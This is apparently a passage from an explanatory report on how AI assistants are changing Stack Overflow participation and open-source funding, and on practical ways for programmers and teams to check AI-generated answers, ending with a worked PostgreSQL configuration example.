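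Some experienced users were also in dispute with the company, and in 2023 moderators and contributors across Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, went on strike. *AI Didn’t Start the Fire* (2025) connects the strike to older tensions and describes how people moved to rival sites such as Codidact and made their own archives of the network's data. A count of users who left would include these people as well as anyone discouraged by AI.

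### Newcomers who don't come back

There is better evidence about newcomers, because researchers compared sites where AI should matter a lot with sites where it should matter less. In *Generative AI and interrupted peripheral participation*, a preprint from August 2026, Junlei Du and four colleagues at Beijing Normal University studied seven Stack Exchange sites from 2016 to 2025. SmarterArticles (2026), in *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question*, reports the share of newcomers who were still active a year after arriving:

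| Sites | Before generative AI | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence, Data Science | 11.5% | 6.0% | Nearly half |
| Statistics, Physics, Chemistry | 12.7% | 9.7% | About a quarter |
| Cooking, Travel | 6.9% | 5.1% | About a quarter |

Du and colleagues used difference-in-differences, the method del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had applied to post counts on Stack Overflow. If retention on the first two sites had fallen only as steeply as on Cooking and Travel, it would have been about 8.5% instead of 6.0%. This rough comparison suggests that slightly under half the drop was specific to the sites with the most code. Du and colleagues also ran placebo tests, pretending that ChatGPT had appeared in an earlier year.

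They describe a gradient, with larger losses where an AI can more easily produce an answer and a user can more easily check it. That holds in percentage points (5.5, 3.0 and 1.8), but the relative falls in the last two rows are about the same. The evidence therefore supports a difference between the two code-heavy sites and the rest more strongly than it supports a smooth gradient. One of those two sites is also about artificial intelligence. ChatGPT may have brought it curious visitors who were unlikely to stay, which would lower retention even if nobody replaced the site with a chatbot.

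Retention of regular users, those with at least ten recorded interactions, fell only slightly on the code-heavy sites, from 57.7% to 54.1%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This seems to conflict with Ching's finding, but Ching studied a much larger site and defined experienced users by reputation. Even with stable retention, a group shrinks if too few newcomers replace the people who leave. The connected core of the Data Science site fell from 70 users in 2019 to four in 2024. Activity on the two code-heavy sites had peaked in 2020, so ChatGPT can't explain the whole decline.

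People often joined a site by asking a basic question. The question may have added little to the archive, but the person might return with a harder one and eventually answer other people's. Sites that offer more than answers may lose fewer participants. Researchers who studied Reddit communities on the same technical subjects as Stack Overflow found virtually no drop in participation after ChatGPT appeared, and suggested that people also went there for company.

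### Open-source projects with more users and fewer visitors

Tailwind CSS, a free tool for styling web pages, shows how a project can lose income while its use grows. Its creator reported that visits to the documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and that revenue was down close to 80%, even though the tool was more popular than ever. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly downloads rose while Stack Overflow questions about the tool declined.

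Many users found out about the company's paid products through the documentation. An agent that can already write Tailwind code doesn't need to open those pages, and wouldn't buy anything if it did. Revenue fell twice as far as traffic, so lost visits may not be the only cause of the revenue drop. The company sells ready-made page components, which an AI assistant can also write. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

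Other projects get more contact than they want. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said that about 20% of the security reports the project received in 2025 were AI-generated junk. Volunteers spent hours checking reports of vulnerabilities that didn't exist.

Koren and colleagues built an economic model of what could happen if Tailwind's experience became widespread. In the model, people start and share projects because users who deal with a project directly bring its maintainers money, job offers or recognition. "Vibe coding", in which an AI agent builds the software with little or no manual coding, makes it easier to use existing packages and write new ones, but users who go through an agent bring maintainers none of these rewards.

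Let v be the share of use that goes through agents. A maintainer's reward per user is then multiplied by 1 − v, and in the long run so is the number of shared packages. The benefit to users, compared with a world without vibe coding, is

U / U₀ = (change in average quality) × (gain from AI) × (1 − v)^(1/σ)

where σ describes how easily one package can replace another. With v = 0.7 and the values Koren and colleagues prefer (σ = 1.5, and a parameter of 3 for how easily people switch between direct use and agents), this gives

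U / U₀ ≈ 0.95 × 1.49 × 0.45 ≈ 0.64

The model predicts that each package becomes 49% more useful, but there are 70% fewer packages and their average quality is slightly lower, so users end up about 36% worse off. In the short run, when developers use AI but users still visit the projects, it predicts gains instead.

In this example, AI makes a new package only about 12% cheaper to develop. For as many people to start projects as before, maintainers' income per user could fall by no more than 11%, but in the model it falls by 70%. Users who go through agents would have to bring in at least 84% as much income as direct users. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI platforms could share subscription revenue with the packages their agents use, much as Spotify pays musicians.

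The prediction depends on the assumption that only direct users reward maintainers. Many important projects have paid staff or support from companies and foundations, which could continue no matter how people use the code. The value of σ comes from a study of video games, because nobody has estimated it for open-source packages. So the model is better for identifying which projects are at risk, those that depend on visitors, than for predicting how many packages will disappear.

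### The feedback argument

These losses could eventually affect people who have never visited a forum. When a programmer asks an assistant about a new problem, nobody else sees the answer or corrects it if it's wrong. In a private chat, mozway's comments on the pandas questions would have helped one person at most. Fewer tested answers about new software accumulate in public, so later models have less to learn from and people who search find less to read.

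Sun (2026), in *When AI Improves Answers but Slows Knowledge Creation*, turned this argument into a mathematical model. It distinguishes routine questions, which add nothing lasting to the archive, from questions whose answers create reusable knowledge. The archive also loses value as software changes and links break. If K is the amount of useful material, λ the share that goes out of date each month and h the amount people add, the archive stops shrinking or growing when

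h = λK

Suppose programmers meet 1,000 instructive new problems a month. They solve 40% privately, post half of the rest, and get answers to 80% of the questions they post. That adds 240 answers a month to the public archive. If 2% of the archive goes out of date each month, it settles at 12,000 current answers. If AI raises the share solved privately to 80%, the archive gains only 80 answers a month and settles at 4,000. If experts also leave and only 40% of posted questions get an answer, it settles at 2,000.

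The loss could be worse than this, because people have less reason to post when they expect no reply, and answering takes more work when there is less earlier material to draw on. Sun shows that there can be a minimum size below which an archive can't recover. If AI tools get worse at new subjects because the archive has shrunk, some people will start posting again, which could slow the loss, but it's unclear whether anyone will still be there to answer them.

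### Do models still need the threads?

Models became much better at programming during the same years in which people almost stopped posting public questions, so the drop in questions did not quickly make models worse. A slower effect is still possible, because those models were trained on about 15 years of older threads. Any harm should appear first in their answers about new software.

A model can learn from the documentation and source code that come with new software. The pandas release notes recorded the removal of `append` on the day it happened. Documentation and error messages helped the models that Misra and colleagues tested on library versions. A coding agent can also discover undocumented things, such as a crash that happens only when two particular libraries run together.

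This is a good reply for models, but what an agent discovers usually stays in the record of that session. If an AI company trains on such records, information about the crash may reach its next model, but it won't reach people searching the web or a rival company's model. Someone also has to write good documentation, and Tailwind's experience suggests that AI use can reduce the income that pays for that work.

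Another reply is that the missing questions were mostly duplicates. Han and colleagues did find that basic Python questions disappeared fastest. But if Python questions fell as steeply as the site's total, advanced ones fell too, by about 86%. Some of the missing advanced questions would have been duplicates, but it seems unlikely that nearly all of them were.

In the October statement quoted by Slashdot, Stack Overflow responded that its knowledge now reaches people through AI tools. Selling access to old answers earns the company money, but it still has to attract people to write new ones. It recently brought back Developer Story, a profile where programmers can show their expertise and contributions, which at least addresses the loss of recognition. Its product for companies, Stack Internal, collects knowledge that outsiders can't read.

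Stack Overflow for Agents comes closer to a solution, because it lets agents publish what they find instead of leaving it in a private session. In Sun's model, publishing solutions found with AI makes up for the questions people no longer post, but it doesn't bring back the people who used to answer the questions that are still posted. An exchange for agents also needs some independent check, or it could spread mistakes the way shared instruction files spread the invented package `react-codeshift`.

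### What evidence would decide it?

The share of posted questions that get a good answer would help show whether Stack Overflow has lost answerers as well as questions. According to Sun, if fewer people post but that share holds steady or rises, the main cause is that people are solving problems privately. If posting and the share both fall on a site that is short of answerers, the site must also have lost people willing to answer. Researchers would need to compare questions of similar difficulty, since the ones people still post are harder.

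Du and colleagues found that the median wait for a first answer rose by two to five hours on all three groups of sites. This could mean that fewer people are answering. But it is weak evidence that AI is responsible, because harder questions also take longer to answer and the wait grew even on Cooking and Travel.

To find out whether models need public threads, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with question-and-answer posts and one without, and test both on software released after the posts stopped. They would have to give both models the same documentation and let both run code. If the model without the posts did just as well, including on problems the documentation doesn't mention, the feedback argument would be much weaker for AI. Existing tests can't settle this. Cipollone and colleagues found the largest gaps in models' knowledge for the newest library versions,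 which fits the argument, but new versions also have less example code.

The effect on human readers would be easier to measure. Researchers could collect the new error messages from a major software release, wait six months and count how many have a correct public explanation. Doing the same for a comparable 2019 release, using archived pages, would show how many public explanations are now missing.

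## How can a programmer or a team check an AI answer?

Programmers can test only some of the claims in an AI answer by running the code. The rest need other checks, such as reading the documentation or asking a colleague. Checking everything would use up much of the time the assistant saved, so programmers have to decide which checks are worth making.

| Kind of claim | Check | What it catches | What it misses |
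|---|---|---|---|
| This code does the job | Run it, then test it with awkward inputs such as an empty table | Crashes and wrong results | Cases nobody tried, security holes, functions due for removal |
| This is the right command or option | Read the official documentation for the installed version | Invented options, deprecated functions, defaults that have changed | Bugs, errors in the documentation, speed with real data |
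| Install this package | Open its registry page and history first | Invented names, lookalikes, new or abandoned packages | A trusted package that an attacker has taken over |
| Our system works like this | Ask the owner | Outdated internal pages, exceptions nobody wrote down | Whatever the owner has forgotten or never knew |

### Tests written by the same model

Somebody has to decide what result a test should expect. If that is left to the model that wrote the code, the test may repeat the code's mistake. Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders of $100 or more, but the model writes code that gives it only on orders above $100. If the model is then asked for tests, it may write one that expects no discount at exactly $100. That test would pass and make the bug look intentional.

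In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty Python programs written by five models and asked the same models for tests. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when the model saw only the task description in a new conversation.

Telling the models to reason step by step or check their own tests didn't close the gap, and neither did writing more tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it saw the code and was told to check its work, but these caught fewer faults than the 4,374 it wrote from the task descriptions alone.

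Both detection rates are probably lower than a programmer would see in practice, because the researchers deliberately kept faults that were hard to find and used mostly small models. The comparison between the two rates is more useful. A programmer who wants a model to write tests should ask for them in a new conversation and leave out the code. Writing down the right results for a few cases before reading the code is better still.

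Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, is a poor guide to whether the tests expect the right results. The tests that Konstantinou and colleagues generated from task descriptions ran 96% to 99% of the lines but missed three quarters of the faults. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found only a weak link between coverage and the number of bugs caught when models wrote tests from buggy code. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), about 4% of generated tests failed because they expected the wrong result, and a coverage tool can still count the lines those tests ran.

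A project's existing tests are more independent, but they cover only what people had already thought to test. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced human changes to open-source projects with AI-written ones and reran the projects' tests. Manual inspection then found mistakes in code that had passed them.

### Documentation, registry pages and owners

Before opening the documentation, a programmer needs to know which version of the library is installed. For pandas, `pip show pandas` gives the version number, and the documentation site has separate pages for each version. Programmers can also catch more problems in a test run by turning warnings into errors with `python -W error`. In the last versions before 2.0, pandas still ran `append` but printed a warning, so this option would have stopped the program at that line more than a year before the update broke it.

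Checking that a package name exists isn't enough, because somebody may already have registered a name that an AI invented. Raj and Sahu's detector got 82% of its signal from two things that a person can also look up: the number of maintainers and whether the package links to a GitHub repository. These are only clues, since an attacker can link to somebody else's repository.

It is safer to copy the installation command from the project's own website. The registry page then shows when the first version was released and how regularly new ones have followed. Both steps must come before installation.

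Asking another AI model is a weaker check than it seems. When Raj and Sahu gave a larger model the cases that a small model from the same family had failed, the larger model also failed about 84% of them.

For an internal system, the owner is often the only good source. A specific question such as "Is this page still right, and what else uses this setting?" will get a more useful reply than "Does this look OK?" Owners can be wrong too, so it helps to compare their answers with the system's current settings.

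### When is a check worth the time?

A check pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d the share of errors the check catches, L the loss from an unnoticed error and c the cost of the check. L should include only the extra loss compared with finding the error now.

Suppose an answer has a 3% chance of being wrong (p), a check has an 80% chance of catching the error (d), and missing it would lose 10 hours of work (L). The check is then worth doing if it takes less than p × d × L = 0.03 × 0.8 × 600 minutes, or about 14 minutes. If L is only 30 minutes, the limit is about 43 seconds, so someone writing a script to use once can reasonably run it and see whether it works.

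False alarms, where a check rejects a correct answer, also take time. The formula in *DATUM* (2026), a paper on checking AI reasoning, includes a human review for every rejected answer. If 5% of correct answers fail the check and each false alarm takes half an hour to sort out, false alarms add an average of about a minute and a half per answer. The check in the example would then be worth 13 minutes instead of 14.

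Each check also makes the next one less valuable. After an answer passes a check that catches 80% of errors, the chance that it is wrong falls from 3% to about 0.6%. A second check of the same quality is then worth only about three minutes, and may be worth less because the remaining errors are probably harder to find. It usually makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort, but *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) points out that the one taking the least effort isn't right for every answer.

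The rule assumes that the programmer will act on the answer unless a check finds a problem. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which is about AI agents relying on stored information, adds the option of not acting at all. With that option, a check is worthless if no result would change the decision. Suppose a programmer wants to delete an old database table. Keeping it means losing the equivalent of one hour of work, while deleting it wrongly means losing 2,000. If there is still a 0.5% chance of a mistake after a clean check, the expected loss from deleting is 10 hours, which is more than the loss from keeping the table. The programmer should therefore skip the check and keep the table, unless a backup would make the mistake much less damaging.

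Estimating p and L is the hard part. Measured error rates range from 2% or 3% of responses, for invented packages, to about half, for the difficult version problems that Misra and colleagues chose. Over that range, with d at 80% and L at 10 hours, a check could be worth from 10 minutes to four hours. A team can keep a record of answers that turned out to be wrong, but the record will leave out errors nobody noticed.

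L is even harder to estimate because a few errors can account for most of the loss. Suppose 99 out of 100 unnoticed errors waste half an hour each and the other wastes 1,000 hours. The average loss is about 10.5 hours, but nearly every error a programmer remembers will have wasted half an hour. If errors are independent, a programmer has a better than one-in-three chance of going through 100 of them without meeting one that wastes 1,000 hours.

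The rule is therefore most useful for distinguishing checks worth seconds from checks worth hours. When p × d × L is close to c, checking and not checking work out about equally well on average, so a slightly wrong estimate does little harm to someone who both spends the time checking and bears the loss from a missed error. But *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that a small change in the ability of the AI or the worker can make the worker abruptly stop checking. This can be expensive for an employer, who pays for the outage while the programmer saves the time.

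### Retrieving the right documentation

An AI model is less likely to give a wrong answer if it is given current documentation. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, built a system that works out which libraries a task needs, fetches their documentation, writes the code and checks it. They tested it on 300 tasks that use fast-changing Python libraries such as LangChain, a library for building AI applications.

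Compared with asking the model for code directly, the system reduced library errors by 38% for GPT-5 and 55% for Mistral. GPT-5 made 64 fewer errors, but 18 of those were unused imports, which are usually harmless. The share of GPT-5's files counted as correct rose only from 81% to 85%, and a file counted as correct if it compiled, whether or not it did what the task asked.

Retrieval seems to have been the most useful part. With the DeepSeek-V3 model, the full system made 114 library errors, compared with 132 without the compilation step and 177 without retrieval.

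A model that has the right page may still not follow it. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, gave 11 models information about 270 recent changes in Python libraries. Among the answers that tried to use the new version, 43% ran when the model had only a short description of the change, and 66% when it also had the full documentation. Some answers still used the old function. The models were mostly older and small, so current ones may do better.

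Prompting the models to reason about the documentation or review their code against it raised the share of code that ran by about 11 percentage points. Self-checking did not help the models that Konstantinou and colleagues tested, perhaps because they were working from their own faulty code rather than a reliable outside text. A programmer who asks an assistant to review its code should therefore paste in the documentation page for the installed version.

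### Showing the evidence

An AI answer can sound well sourced without linking to any source. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied about 369,000 AI answers from real conversations on all kinds of subjects. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The saved conversations may have lost some links that users saw, so the real gap could be smaller.

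In 29% of these cases, the user's next message questioned or disputed the answer. That is a reasonable start, but asking the assistant "Are you sure?" adds no independent evidence. It is more useful to ask for the page, its version and date, and the exact sentence that supports the claim, and then find that sentence on the page.

Quoted passages seem to be a good compromise between a bare link and an explanation. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people judged AI answers about science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group got the whole article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third an AI-written explanation. People given the paragraphs worked faster than those given the article and were about as accurate. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them missed more errors. The researchers had told the model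 to justify the answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. For complicated answers, the full article may still be best.

In *HoT* (2025), people checked answers faster when the system highlighted the supporting facts, but they also became more likely to accept the answers. Making evidence easy to find can make a wrong answer look well supported.

### Finding the passage behind an answer

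A quoted passage may be relevant to an answer even if the model didn't use it. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes BLIP, a tool that addresses this problem by looking for a small part of a document that leads the model to the same answer.

Let M(P, Q) be the model's answer to question Q when it sees only passage P, and let A be its answer from the whole document. BLIP looks for a passage such that

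M(P, Q) = A, but M(P without s, Q) ≠ A for every sentence s in P

where "=" means that the answers have the same meaning. The passage is enough to reproduce the answer, and removing any one sentence changes it. BLIP splits the document into blocks, ranks them by relevance and finds a set that gives the same answer. It then removes sentences for as long as the answer stays the same.

With this method, a reader had about 3% to 12% of the text to review across five collections of documents, including scientific papers and legal contracts. Asking a model which sentences it had used worked much less well. Depending on the model, the sentences it named reproduced the answer in only 53% to 74% of cases. Finding a passage with BLIP cost slightly more than answering the original question.

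Eight people rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages from an ordinary relevance search. They thought BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time.

BLIP can find the text behind an answer whether the answer is right or wrong. If an assistant relies on an outdated wiki page, BLIP should find the outdated sentence, so the programmer can ask the page's owner about it. It can also find a passage that gives the right answer by coincidence. For example, a model might get a paper's publication year from an unrelated entry in the paper's reference list. Because BLIP searches only the text the model received, it can't trace an answer that came from training. Lin and colleagues didn't test it on programming documentation.

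### Explaining code so that people can check it

Some mistakes are hard to find because the request was unclear. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined 394 faults in code by DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. A reader could have recognized about 82% of them from a precise description of the program in plain language. Nearly half of those arose because the request had left open something only the person who made it could settle, such as whether the program should report an error or quietly return a default value.

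One tool translates code into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, so its description is less likely than a free-form summary to leave out a mistake. A model then compares the description with the user's request and asks the user about suspicious lines. After the user answers, other software checks details such as whether the program uses its libraries correctly.

The share of programs that passed all their tests rose from 29–73% to 65–94%, depending on the model and the tasks. These figures come mostly from simulations in which a language model that could see the correct solution played the user. Real users often don't know so precisely what they want. The researchers also tested the tool with eight people, half of them non-programmers, on only two tasks each, and got results between those of the two simulations.

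The tool also slowed people down, most noticeably on short tasks. With GPT-5.4, it asked roughly nine questions per ordinary task and 86 per financial task, and at least a third of the questions led to no change in the code. It missed requirements that nothing in the request suggested and mistakes that the model lacked the knowledge to recognize.

### Bringing back the discussion

An assistant can also show community posts beside its answers. When Wang and colleagues tested the Kaggle chatbot, 22 of the 28 learners opened at least one of these posts, and ten said they did so to verify the answer. They read 77 posts in total.

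The learners got better grades with this chatbot than when they browsed Kaggle themselves or used GPT-4o without retrieval. Hiding the posts didn't significantly lower their grades, so retrieval seems to explain most of the improvement. But showing the posts did get learners to look at sources, which may matter more when an answer is wrong.

### What a team can set up

A team can make checks easier for everyone and limit the damage when someone skips one. Incidents and the cost rule support the following practices more than experiments do.

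Internal documents should have an owner and an expiry date. An expiry date is more useful than the date of the last edit because it makes somebody confirm that the instructions still work. After that date, the page should carry a warning, and the AI assistant should either leave the page out of its answers or repeat the warning. This might have helped at Amazon, where an AI tool drew bad advice from an outdated wiki. Owners with too many pages will renew them without reading, so short expiry periods are best kept for instructions that could do damage. Outdated material is a problem in code too, and *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (2026) studies what happens when a model receives old versions of parts of a project.

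A record of solved problems can replace some of what public threads provided. A useful entry gives the error message, the versions involved, the fix, how someone confirmed it, and what didn't work. It should also show whether a person or only an agent confirmed the fix, because later agents may otherwise treat a guess as established. Such notes can also fill gaps in official documentation. *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge* (2026) describes a system that fills these gaps using Stack Overflow posts.

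A list of approved packages works best if the installation tool enforces it. The tool then refuses to install a package whose name the AI invented, even if an attacker has registered that name. Approval has to be quick, or people will find ways around it. The list doesn't help if an approved package later receives a malicious update. Waiting a few days before accepting new versions gives others time to discover the problem, but it also delays security fixes.

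A second reader is worth the time for changes that are hard to undo or that affect other teams. The reader should see the original question, the proposed change, the source and the plan for undoing it. They should form an opinion before reading the assistant's explanation, because explanations made people miss errors in the study by Irons and colleagues. If every small change needs a second reader, approval soon becomes a formality.

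### One case: changing a database setting

Suppose a nightly sales report from a PostgreSQL database takes 40 minutes, and a programmer asks an AI assistant how to speed it up. The assistant replies that the report is sorting more data than fits in memory, and recommends raising the `work_mem` setting from 4 MB to 256 MB for the whole server. It adds that `work_mem` is the most memory each connection can use, and that the database needs a restart.

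The programmer separates the answer into claims and checks each one:

| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The sort doesn't fit in memory | Run the report on a copy of the database with `EXPLAIN ANALYZE`, which shows how each step ran | True: the sort wrote 180 MB to disk |
| 256 MB will fix it | Change the setting for one session on the copy | True: the report takes 15 minutes |
| The limit applies to each connection | Read the documentation for the installed version, 16 | False: it applies to each sort or similar operation, and one query can run several |
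| The database needs a restart | Read the same page | False |
| The server has enough memory | Ask the owner | Doubtful: it has 32 GB, and an order system shares it |

The test on the copy couldn't have revealed the memory problem because only one person was using the copy. The owner says about 100 connections are busy at midday. If each ran two large sorts at once, they could use 100 × 2 × 256 MB, or about 50 GB. This is unlikely, since most orders need only small sorts and the setting is a maximum, but running out of memory could stop the shop.

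Asking the owner was clearly worth the 20 minutes it took. Suppose the server-wide change had a 20% chance of causing trouble, an outage would take up 40 hours of work, and the owner would spot the problem 70% of the time. Asking would then save up to 5.6 hours on average. Even if the programmer had overestimated the risk tenfold, the average saving would be up to about 34 minutes, which is still longer than the conversation.

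The programmer now looks for a smaller change. PostgreSQL can apply the setting to a single transaction, a group of commands that the database treats as one unit. Adding

`SET LOCAL work_mem = '256MB';`

at the start of the report's transaction gives the report more memory, and the old value returns when the transaction ends. If something goes wrong, somebody will probably have to spend half an hour running the report again. With a 5% chance of that, a second reader who catches 70% of problems would save about one minute on average, so the programmer doesn't ask for one.

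The owner agrees to the smaller change. The programmer adds the line to the report, watches the server's memory on the first night, and records the version, the test results and the reason for not changing the whole server. This record expires at the next PostgreSQL upgrade.
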